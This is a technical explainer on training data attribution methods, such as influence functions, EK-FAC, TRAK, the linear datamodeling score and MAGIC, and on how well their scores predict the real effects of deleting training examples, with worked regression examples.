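# Training data attribution scores and the size of their real effects on model behavior

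## What an attribution score predicts

Training data attribution traces a machine learning model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method takes a trained model and one of its outputs and gives each training example an attribution score, which estimates how much the example raises or lowers that output. Researchers use the scores to find mislabeled data, work out where a strange answer came from, and choose which examples to delete before retraining.

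Interpretability research also uses the word "attribution" for two other things. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares all three. Feature attribution measures how parts of an input, such as the words of a prompt, affect a model's output. Component attribution does the same for neurons, layers and other internal parts of the network. Data attribution concerns the training examples that shaped the model.

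The obvious way to learn what a training example contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Retraining on changed data to observe the effect that a score predicts is called counterfactual retraining. When the only change is the removal of one example, the resulting change in the output is that example's leave-one-out effect. Measuring this effect for every example in a set of 25,000 would take 25,000 training runs, and more in practice, because two runs on identical data differ a little by chance. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language account of the company's work on the subject, calls repeated retraining "prohibitively expensive". Researchers therefore estimate the effect, and never check the great majority of scores against a retrained model.

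### The influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which the statistician Frank Hampel described in 1974 and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to deep learning. It gives the rate at which the output changes when one training example is given slightly more weight, rather than deleted.

Write $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the training examples, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts example $z$ badly. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

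$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to one example $z$. The best parameters shift to some $\theta^*(\epsilon)$, and at this new minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(z_i, \theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. The sum contributes the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The last term contributes the gradient of the example. Solving for the rate gives

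$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Parameters by themselves interest hardly anyone, so the final step picks a measured output $f(\theta)$: a differentiable quantity, usually the loss or the log-probability of one particular response. The chain rule then yields the influence of $z$ on $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

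The rightmost factor in the product is the example gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$. With the minus sign, it is the push that training on $z$ exerts on the parameters. This push is almost zero when the model already predicts the example almost perfectly and strong when it predicts the example badly. Koh and Liang point out that outliers can dominate a model for this reason.

The inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a change in the parameters. The same push moves the parameters far in directions where the average loss is flat, but only slightly where it rises steeply, because there even a small movement makes the model worse on many other examples. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. When they left it out for a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the classifier recognize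 a test image of a 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. In fact, many of the harmful images were also 7s.

The output gradient $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ comes last and converts the parameter change into a change in the measured output. An example can change the parameters a lot and still score zero if the output does not depend on the directions in which they moved.

Papers use different sign conventions for the score. When the measured output is log-probability, a positive score means that more weight on the example makes the response more likely. Koh and Liang measure the loss on a test example, so a helpful training example gets a negative score. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, flip the sign so that supporting examples get positive scores, and also drop a constant factor of $1/N$.

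For simple models, the formula predicts the effect of an actual deletion very well. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on images of the ten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones. But the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the minimum is unique, and a neural network usually satisfies neither condition.

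In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) identified five sources of the mismatch between influence function estimates and the results of retraining, and traced most of it to three. First, retraining from a new random start can end in a different solution, while the formula describes a small move away from the current one. Second, practitioners add a constant to the curvature, called damping, so that they can invert it, and damping also holds the parameters near their current values. Third, training normally stops before the network has fully converged, so a retrained network may differ from the original simply because it had longer to fit the rest of the data. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions do approximate the "proximal Bregman response function" well. This function describes the result of nudging the trained network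 to fit one example less closely, with a penalty on any change to its other predictions or its weights.

Bae and colleagues treat this as a partial defense of influence estimates. In their view, the nudged network is good enough for finding mislabeled examples, and the effect of longer training is not something people wanted to measure. That seems right, but the estimates are less useful to someone who plans to delete data and train again, because that person will get the retrained network rather than the nudged one. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

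### EK-FAC and TRAK

For a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) approximates it. The method starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature that is never negative, and treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, it combines two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. These matrices give a set of directions in parameter space, and EK-FAC re-estimates the curvature along each one. Inverting the approximate matrix then means dividing by these curvatures plus the damping. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to compute influence in language models of up to 52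 billion parameters, using only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers. They measured influence on the log-probability of a whole completion given its prompt.

*TRAK* (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel; Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) computes the same kind of score by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. This turns the problem into a logistic regression in which each example is represented only by its gradient, and a long-established formula gives the leave-one-out effect. Random projection first shrinks the gradients to a workable length. TRAK averages its estimates over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, then moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount, which sets the smallest ones to zero. The measured output is the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its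 probability.

Neither method comes with much evidence that its scores are the right size. Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC by its correlation with the nudged network of Bae and colleagues, because retraining took too much compute, and they leave open how well the nudged network reflects real training. Park and colleagues did retrain models, but their benchmark, the linear datamodeling score, is a rank correlation. They also dropped two terms from the logistic regression formula because these had little effect on the estimates. One of the terms contains $p(1-p)$ for every training example. If $p$ were 0.9 throughout, leaving this term out would multiply every score by 0.09 without changing the rank correlation.

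### From a score to a predicted change

A raw influence score is a derivative per unit of weight, and a unit of weight is enormous. In the average loss each example has a weight of $1/N$, so one full unit on a single example amounts to $N$ extra copies of it, as much as the entire training set. Removing the example changes its weight by only $-1/N$. The predicted change in the measured output is therefore

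$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z)}{N}.$$

Suppose a model is trained on 25,000 examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts and responses. The measured output is the mean log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of one particular refusal. If one training example has a score of 500, the score predicts that removing the example will lower the mean log-probability by 500/25,000, or 0.02.

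If the fall is even across the response, each token's probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.02}$, or about 0.98. A token at 0.90 drops to about 0.88. All other tokens together have only 0.12, so it is still the most likely token, and a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same refusal as before. Over 50 tokens, the small falls add up to 1, and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so this exact refusal becomes roughly a third as likely as it was. But the model can refuse in many other ways, and a user would see no difference in behavior if it wrote "I'm not able to help with that" instead of "I can't help with that".

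The same attribution score of 500 can correspond to a tiny change or a large one, depending on which quantity one looks at.

The size of a score also depends on convention. The same example would have scored 25,000 if the measured output had been the total log-probability of the 50 tokens instead of their mean. Grosse and colleagues report scores per added copy of a training sequence. They interpret a score of 1 to mean that one more copy raises the log-probability of the entire completion by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare in their data, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence above 1. The imaginary fine-tuning example, whose removal lowers the total by exactly 1, would be at the very top of their range. This is less surprising given that they studied pretraining, where one sequence is a far smaller share of the data than one example in 25,000.

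The choice of loss also changes the size of a score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds. For a single token, the two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is $(1-p)$ times as long, which makes it 100 times shorter at a probability of 0.99. Because tokens in a document have different probabilities, switching to the negative log-odds can also reorder the documents, and Yu and colleagues found that it often improved the order.

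Some scores have no units. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale the gradients to length one so that a few very large ones don't dominate, which makes each score a cosine between $-1$ and 1. The cosine measures how closely two gradients agree in direction. Dividing it by $N$ does not give a predicted change in log-probability, because that prediction needs the gradients' lengths, which the rescaling removes.

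The standard way to score a group of examples is to add up their individual scores. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, states the assumption behind this practice, that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of the separate leave-one-out effects. Redundant data breaks this assumption. If ten documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, while removing all ten removes the fact. Adding up the ten leave-one-out effects would then greatly underestimate the effect of removing the whole set, even if each one was accurate.

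### Ranking, scale and behavior

How useful an attribution score is depends on what it is used for. Someone who wants to read the ten documents that contributed most to an answer only needs the scores to rank documents correctly by effect, even if every score is too large or too small by the same factor.

Someone deciding whether a deletion is worth the cost of a training run needs scores with the right scale as well as the right ranking. Suppose the scores predict falls of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for three deletions, but retraining shows falls of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The ranking is perfect, but every prediction is too small by a factor of ten. The error shows up in the calibration slope, which is the slope of a regression of the measured changes on the predicted ones. Here the slope is 10, and it would be 1 if the scores had the right scale.

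*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) points out that the usual tests of attribution scores, which are Pearson correlation, rank correlation and the linear datamodeling score, all ignore scale. It proposes comparing the predicted and actual shifts directly and splitting the error into direction, scale and bias. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, validated its scores by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, but it cautions that this does not show that the scores predict the size of retraining's effect.

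The behavioral effect size is the change, in percentage points, in how often a model shows a behavior after its training data changes. An attribution score can predict this change poorly even if it ranks effects on its measured output perfectly and has a calibration slope of 1 for that output.

The refusal example shows how much the two can differ. A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, has a probability of about 0.5%, which falls to about 0.2% after the deletion. Even if all the lost probability went to responses that comply with the request, this would lower the refusal rate by only a third of a percentage point. The deletion's effect on all the other possible refusals could matter far more, and the score for one response does not measure that effect.

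A small score could also go with a large effect on behavior. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.505, and the first token of a compliant answer has 0.495. The same fall of 0.02 in the refusal token's log-probability reverses their order. A model that always picks the most likely token then switches from refusing to complying, even though the measured output barely changes. On a set of test questions with many such near-ties, these switches could add up to a large change in behavior.

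Alignment researchers want to change how often a model refuses harmful requests, admits that it does not know something, or gives misaligned answers. Models can pick up unwanted traits in fine-tuning, and a natural remedy is to find the responsible examples, delete them and retrain. This fails if one transcript becomes less likely but the trait stays as common as before. Quirke and colleagues note that gradient-based attribution needs a differentiable loss, and that behaviors relevant to alignment are often hard to specify exactly but easier to recognize once they occur. They therefore sample many responses, have a language model rate how strongly each one shows the behavior, and use the ratings as rewards in a reinforcement learning loss. Because this loss covers many responses, it is closer to the behavior than the loss on a single response. But the method still uses gradients at the current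 parameters, so researchers have to count how often the retrained model shows the behavior.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee scored a fine-tuning set of about 25,000 examples for seven behaviors, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. For most of the behaviors, this did little more than removing examples at random. Possible explanations are that the ranking is wrong, that it is right but the effects are too small to see, or that the score tracks a quantity that has little to do with the behavior. Better curvature estimates might help in the first case but would not in the other two.

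## Linear regression: correct rankings, effects understated

For linear regression, the effect of deleting a training example has an exact formula, so anyone can check an influence score without retraining.

### Leverage and the missing factor

Example $i$ has a vector of features $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, and the model predicts $x_i^\top\theta$. Least squares chooses the coefficients $\hat\theta$ that minimize the sum of squared errors, and these satisfy

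$$A\hat\theta = \sum_j x_j y_j, \qquad A = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top.$$

Deleting example $i$ takes $x_i x_i^\top$ out of $A$ and $x_i y_i$ out of the sum on the right. Write $e_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta$ for the example's residual in the full model, and $\Delta$ for the change in the coefficients. Combining the equations from before and after the deletion gives

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)\,\Delta = -x_i e_i, \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta = A^{-1}x_i\,(x_i^\top\Delta - e_i).$$

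The only unknown on the far right is the number $x_i^\top\Delta$. Multiplying through by $x_i^\top$ and solving for it yields

$$\Delta = -\frac{A^{-1}x_i e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i.$$

The quantity $h_i$ is the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1, and is how much the model's prediction for example $i$ rises when that example's target rises by 1. Examples with unusual features have high leverage because few other examples constrain the fit near them.

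The influence estimate, $-A^{-1}x_i e_i$, points in the right direction but lacks the factor $1/(1-h_i)$, which is larger than 1 for any example with nonzero features. The factor is missing because influence functions use the curvature $A$, which still includes the deleted example's contribution.

In a four-point regression, an influence estimate can understate the effect of removing a point by a factor of four. If we fit a line through the origin to $x = 1, 1, 1, 3$ and $y = 1, 1, 1, 6$, then $A = 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12$ and the sum of the products $xy$ is 21, so the slope is $21/12 = 1.75$. Without the last point, the slope is $3/3 = 1.00$, a change of $-0.75$. The last point has a residual of $6 - 5.25 = 0.75$, so its influence estimate is $-3 \times 0.75/12 = -0.1875$ and the predicted slope is 1.5625. The point's leverage is $9/12 = 0.75$, so the true change is $1/(1-0.75) = 4$ times the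 estimate.

Each of the other three points has a leverage of only 1/12. Influence predicts that deleting one of them raises the slope by 0.0625, and the actual increase is 0.068.

The factor's typical size depends on the ratio of coefficients to examples. With $N$ examples and $d$ coefficients, the leverages add up to $d$, so they average $d/N$. With ten coefficients and 25,000 examples, the typical factor is about 1.0004, which is negligible. With half as many coefficients as examples, the average leverage is 0.5 and a typical effect is about twice its estimate. If every example had a leverage of exactly 0.5, the influence scores would rank the examples perfectly and have a calibration slope of 2.

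Influence scores can rank training points incorrectly when leverage varies between points. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) construct a small regression in which one point has the highest influence score, but deleting a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. They also prove that such failures can occur more generally, contrary to the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models.

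Even a point with a very small score can have a very large effect. If the last of the four points is moved to $x = 30$, $y = 60$, the line passes almost exactly through it. Its residual is then 0.1, and influence predicts that deleting it will lower the slope by 0.003. Deleting it actually lowers the slope from 1.997 to 1. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness: the influence score is a leverage-like term times the residual, and a sufficiently extreme point can pull its own residual close to zero.

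### Removing whole groups

Logistic regression has no exact deletion formula, but retraining it takes little compute. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, used it to test summed influence scores on five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam email, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. The training sets had between 1,800 and 55,000 examples. For most datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group in turn.

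To make the task hard, they used not only random groups and random groups from a single class, but also groups of examples that shared a feature value, were clustered by features or by gradients, or had large positive or large negative influence on the loss on one test example. For each group, they compared the predicted and actual changes in a test prediction, in test loss, and in the loss on the removed examples.

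The Spearman rank correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, which surprised Koh and colleagues because many of the predictions were far too small. Some of the correlation probably comes from the hundredfold range of group sizes, since removing more data tends to have a larger effect. But they took some care to separate size from average influence, and the result also held for groups that already existed in the data. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of removing one worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

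Koh and colleagues traced most of the understatement to the same cause as in least squares. They computed a Newton step, which differs from the influence estimate only in using the curvature of the data left after the deletion. The Newton step is exact for least squares. For their logistic models, it very closely matched the results of retraining on most datasets, while the influence estimates were well off. However, it requires more computation, because each new group needs its own inverse curvature matrix.

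They could not explain why the rankings were so good. The mathematics does not guarantee good rankings, since on synthetic data they found pairs of examples for which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs.

### Duplicated points

Least squares also has an exact formula for groups. Stack the feature vectors of a group $S$ as the rows of a matrix $X_S$ and its residuals in a vector $e_S$. Removing the group changes the coefficients by

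$$\Delta_S = -A^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I - M_S)^{-1}\,e_S, \qquad M_S = X_S A^{-1}X_S^\top.$$

The diagonal of $M_S$ contains the leverages of the group's members. The off-diagonal entries, called cross-leverages, measure how strongly the prediction for one member depends on another member's target. Adding up influence scores amounts to setting $M_S$ to zero, which ignores both.

Cross-leverage is largest when examples are copies of each other. For $c$ identical copies, each with leverage $h$, the formula reduces to the summed influence divided by $1 - ch$. Adding a second copy of the point (3, 6) to the original four points gives a slope of $39/21$, or 1.857, and each copy has a leverage of $9/21$. Deleting one copy lowers the slope by only 0.107, because the remaining copy keeps the slope high. Deleting both lowers it by 0.857, eight times as much. The two influence scores add up to a predicted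 fall of 0.122, one seventh of the actual fall.

The copies are redundant, like ten documents that contain the same fact. Hu and colleagues show that the ratio of the group effect to the effect of a single copy grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. Near-copies behave similarly.

Influence scores of opposite sign can also cancel when summed. In the original four-point data, deleting (3, 6) together with two of the points at (1, 1) gives influence scores of $-0.1875$, $0.0625$ and $0.0625$, which sum to $-0.0625$. The slope actually falls by 0.75, twelve times as much as the total predicts. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group total near zero can mean either that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel. Their method splits a group into clusters, computes each cluster's contribution, and reweights the contributions using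 the curvature of the removed examples. It predicted changes in test loss with a higher $R^2$ than plain summing. However, they tested the predictions against the nudged network of Bae and colleagues, so the gain may not carry over to retraining.

### Rescaled influence functions

A cheap repair is to put the missing factor back. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take the Newton step for each single deletion and add these up to predict the effect of removing a group. In linear and logistic regression this means multiplying each influence estimate by $1/(1-h_i)$. For logistic regression the leverage becomes

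$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $A$ is now the Hessian of the total loss. Computing the factor takes little extra time, and the scores still add up, so one set of scores serves for every group.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two estimates with the results of retraining on five classification tasks involving images, email and audio. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, chosen at random, by similarity or by influence. In nearly every case, the rescaled predictions were close to the actual effects, while the ordinary ones were too small. They show this in scatter plots without a summary statistic, so it is hard to say how much the error shrank on average.

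The results across conditions fit the leverage explanation. On movie reviews, ordinary influence was accurate when examples far outnumbered features and got worse as Rubinstein and Hopkins cut the training set. Strong regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, also brought the two estimates together, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when examples are deleted. Rescaling still left some errors on the audio task and on the smallest sets of reviews.

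Their work also largely answers the question that Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples need a similar rescaling factor, ordinary influence understates their effects by roughly the same proportion and still ranks them correctly. But on a task of telling cats from dogs, groups selected in different ways needed very different factors, and ordinary influence ranked them in the wrong order. The rescaled scores remained accurate there.

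Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, later derived how the errors grow for logistic regression on random Gaussian features. When the number of coefficients $d$ is much larger than the number of randomly deleted examples $k$, the influence estimate's error is roughly $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton step's, ignoring logarithms. With 400 coefficients and 4 deletions, it is about 10 times as large. The proof assumes that $d$ and $k$ are both far below the square root of the training set size, so it does not cover models with more parameters than examples.

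Rescaling keeps the diagonal of $M_S$ and still ignores the cross-leverages. The changes in slope from the small regressions above show what it fixes:

| Training data | Deleted | Summed influence | Summed rescaled influence | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four points | (3, 6) | −0.188 | −0.750 | −0.750 |
| Original four points | all three at (1, 1) | 0.188 | 0.205 | 0.250 |
| Original four points | (3, 6) and two at (1, 1) | −0.063 | −0.614 | −0.750 |
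| With a second (3, 6) | one (3, 6) | −0.061 | −0.107 | −0.107 |
| With a second (3, 6) | both (3, 6) | −0.122 | −0.214 | −0.857 |

The estimates are now exact for single deletions and much better for mixed groups, but they still understate the effect of deleting the duplicated pair by three quarters. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a guarantee for groups, but it assumes little overlap between different examples, and duplicates overlap completely.

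### Choosing the most influential subset

So far the group of examples to delete was given, but often the problem is to find the $k$ examples whose joint deletion would change the result most. Economists do this to check whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of people. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Broderick and others, who found that dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households from a microcredit trial changed its result to a statistically significant one of the opposite sign. Trying every set of 16 households would take more than $10^{46}$ years at one second per analysis.

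The usual shortcut is to compute all the influence scores and take the top $k$. Hu and colleagues show that this can fail in two ways in linear regression, even when every score is corrected for leverage and so gives the exact effect of deleting that one point. In amplification, a cluster of similar high-leverage points has modest individual effects but a huge joint effect, like the two copies of (3, 6), so the shortcut misses it. In cancellation, two points each have a large effect in the desired direction, but deleting the second after the first undoes part of the change. Hu and colleagues also criticize the linear datamodeling score for assuming that effects add.

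A slower, adaptive method deletes the most influential point, refits the model, recomputes the scores and repeats. After the first copy of (3, 6) is deleted, the remaining copy's exact effect changes from $-0.107$ to $-0.75$, and the recomputed scores reflect this change. Hu and colleagues found that the adaptive method beat the one-pass shortcut at every subset size in tests on concrete strength, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, the last with a small neural network.

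The two studies differ on how far to trust the greedy algorithm that refits the model after each deletion. Hu and colleagues show that it must fail whenever the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set, because the first point it selects is never dropped. Huang and colleagues found that a version that computes the effect of removing each point exactly was the only algorithm to pass all their tests on synthetic and real data. However, their tests only required finding a small set whose removal reverses the sign of a coefficient, which need not be the best possible set. That is usually enough for auditing a study's conclusion. Retraining after every deletion is infeasible for a large language model.

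### When influence overstates the effect

Influence understates the effect of deletions because it uses too much curvature, and overstates the effect of additions because it uses too little. If we start with only the three points at (1, 1), where the slope is 1 and $A = 3$, and add (3, 6), the new point has a residual of 3. Influence therefore predicts that the slope will rise by $3 \times 3/3 = 3$, to 4. The slope actually rises by 0.75, to 1.75, so the estimate is four times too large, the same factor by which it was too small for the deletion. Koh and colleagues note this reversal and suggest that influence could help assess how vulnerable a model is to an attacker who adds harmful data.

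Influence can also overstate the effect of a deletion if the measured output is a loss. Koh and colleagues found that influence consistently understated effects, except for groups whose removal should lower the test loss. Loss curves upward, so a straight-line extrapolation overstates decreases. For example, when the loss is half the squared error on a test point at $x = 1$, $y = 1.6$, the original slope of 1.75 gives a loss of 0.011. Influence predicts that deleting (3, 6) will lower the loss by 0.028, which would make it negative. The deletion actually moves the line past the test point, and the loss rises by 0.169.

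*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this curvature by adding a term for every pair of examples in a group. The term is positive when the two examples shift the model in similar ways and negative when the shifts oppose each other. It is zero for an output that is linear in the parameters, such as a slope, so it would not help in the four-point example. Heo and colleagues built groups of similar examples for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, and retrained without them. On the harder combinations, ordinary influence had a rank correlation near zero with the actual changes in test loss. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation by as much as 0.67. The high correlations that Koh and colleagues found for logistic regression therefore do not extend to every model and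 every kind of group.

Overstating the effect of added examples matters when people select training data by score. The top of a ranked list tends to fill up with near-duplicates, each scored as if the others were absent. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, identify this over-counting as a weakness of any method that simply takes the highest scores. Heo and colleagues tested the effect by selecting 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model. Fine-tuned on the examples with the highest ordinary influence, the model averaged 57.3 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random selection, and did worse than random on six of the seven. It solved 19% of grade-school math problems, compared with 47% for the random selection. Choosing examples one at a time and discounting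 those similar to earlier picks raised the average to 66.9.

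## Random deletions: the linear datamodeling score and its test on three models

Neural networks have no exact formula for the effect of deleting training examples, so checking their attribution scores requires retraining. This is usually done with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. They wanted a test that did not depend on people judging whether the top-ranked examples looked relevant, or on a side task such as finding mislabeled data.

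### How the score works

For one test example, LDS takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (often half of the data).
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example. Training is partly random, so researchers usually train several times per subset and average the outputs.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the prediction.
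4. Rank the subsets once by predicted output and once by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (the Spearman correlation).

In symbols, with $\tau_i$ for the score of training example $i$ and $f(S_j)$ for the average output after training on subset $S_j$,

$$\text{LDS} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\big[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)\big],\ \Big[\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\ \dots,\ \sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\Big]\Big).$$

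A method's LDS is its average score over many test examples. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable estimate.

All the subsets have the same size, so a method cannot raise its score by predicting that larger deletions have larger effects. This was possible in Koh and colleagues' group tests on logistic regression, where group sizes varied a hundredfold.

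The third step assumes that effects add up, which Park and colleagues justify by pointing out that almost all attribution methods already assume it.

The fourth step discards size. Suppose three retrained models have losses of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03 on a test example, and the scores predict 10, 20 and 900. Both lists increase, so the LDS is a perfect 1, although the third prediction is 90 times the first and the third loss is only 3% higher than the first. Another method that predicts 1.01, 1.00 and 1.03 is never off by more than 0.01, but it gets an LDS of 0.5 because it swaps the order of the first two subsets.

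LDS also does not depend on how much the true outputs vary. If the losses had been 1, 2 and 4, the first method would still have scored 1. A method can therefore have a high LDS even when the training data hardly affects the output.

### Datamodels

The score is named after an earlier method that fits its attribution scores to retraining results. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then ran a linear regression for each test image. The inputs were 50,000 zeros and ones that recorded which training images were in the subset, and the target was the trained classifier's output on the test image. The fitted weight of a training image is its attribution score for that test image, and the whole fitted function is called a datamodel.

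The regression includes a penalty on large weights, because most training images should have little effect on a classifier's output for any one test image. Without the penalty, a regression on all 300,000 classifiers predicted worse than one on 10,000 classifiers with a well-chosen penalty.

Ilyas and colleagues chose as the output the margin, which is the classifier's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. They rejected the more obvious choice, whether the classifier gets the image right, because a yes-or-no outcome discards the classifier's confidence and linear regression handles such outcomes badly.

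On random halves of the training set that the regression had not used, the predicted margins correlated with the actual margins, averaged over 100 classifiers per subset, at above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, and pooling alone produces a high correlation because some images are easy and have a large margin whatever the training subset. But Ilyas and colleagues report that the relationship was also strongly linear for individual images, which is a harder test.

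Datamodel weights are in units of margin because the regression fits them to actual margins. A weight of 0.05 predicts that removing the training image will lower the margin by 0.05. The classifier is wrong whenever the margin is below zero, so the weights can also predict how much data one would have to remove to cause a mistake, which scores with an arbitrary scale cannot do even if their LDS is perfect.

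Hardly anyone has enough compute to train a larger model 300,000 times. Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" for this reason, and present TRAK as a way to get similar accuracy with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

### How training noise lowers the score

Two training runs on the same subset give different outputs, and no attribution score can predict the difference. This noise lowers the LDS of every method, however good its scores are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a formula from 1904 to work out by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the output between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. If $\rho$ is the correlation without any noise, then averaging $R$ runs per subset gives

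$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The formula is for ordinary correlation, but in their experiments rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02.

For ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, the median $\lambda$ over test images was 3.43. On an image with this ratio, perfect scores would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with the customary five. Noise matters less when researchers fine-tune a pretrained model, because every run starts from the same parameters. The median was 0.19 for BERT, an older language model, on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. At these medians, the highest possible correlations with five runs per subset are 0.98 and 0.96.

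An LDS of 0.4 can therefore be respectable in one experiment and poor in another. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. They also correct a second bias, from computing rank correlations on few subsets. With this second correction, 32 subsets were as informative as 96 without it.

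The same formula gives a rough estimate for small deletions. If effects add up, the variance between random subsets is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data kept. Going from random halves to random deletions of 1% makes this variance about 25 times smaller. If the noise stays the same, $\lambda$ for ResNet-9 rises from 3.43 to about 87. Perfect scores would then have a correlation of 0.11 with the results of single runs, and it would take about 370 runs per subset to reach 0.9. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case of one deleted example in *dattri*, a benchmark of attribution methods, and found every method they tried close to chance on neural networks.

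### MAGIC: differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove the noise by fixing everything random about training, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the same training set always produces exactly the same model. They delete an example by setting its weight to zero, which keeps all other examples in their places in the sequence. Any change in the output is then due to the deletion, and a method could in principle predict it perfectly.

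Ordinary attribution estimates how models would behave on average if someone trained new ones without the example. Ilyas and Engstrom instead ask how one particular model would have turned out without it. They argue that people investigating a model they already have usually want to know the latter.

MAGIC predicts the answer with a straight line. Give each training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in the original run, and let $f(w)$ be the output of the model that results from training with these weights. The predicted change from deleting a set $R$ of examples is

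$$\Delta f \approx -\sum_{i\in R} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

There is no division by $N$ because a weight of 1 here means one copy of the example. MAGIC computes the derivatives, which are influence scores, by applying the chain rule to every step of the actual training run. Unlike the classical formula, this method doesn't assume the model is at a minimum and doesn't need the inverse curvature. Its scores also reflect the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps.

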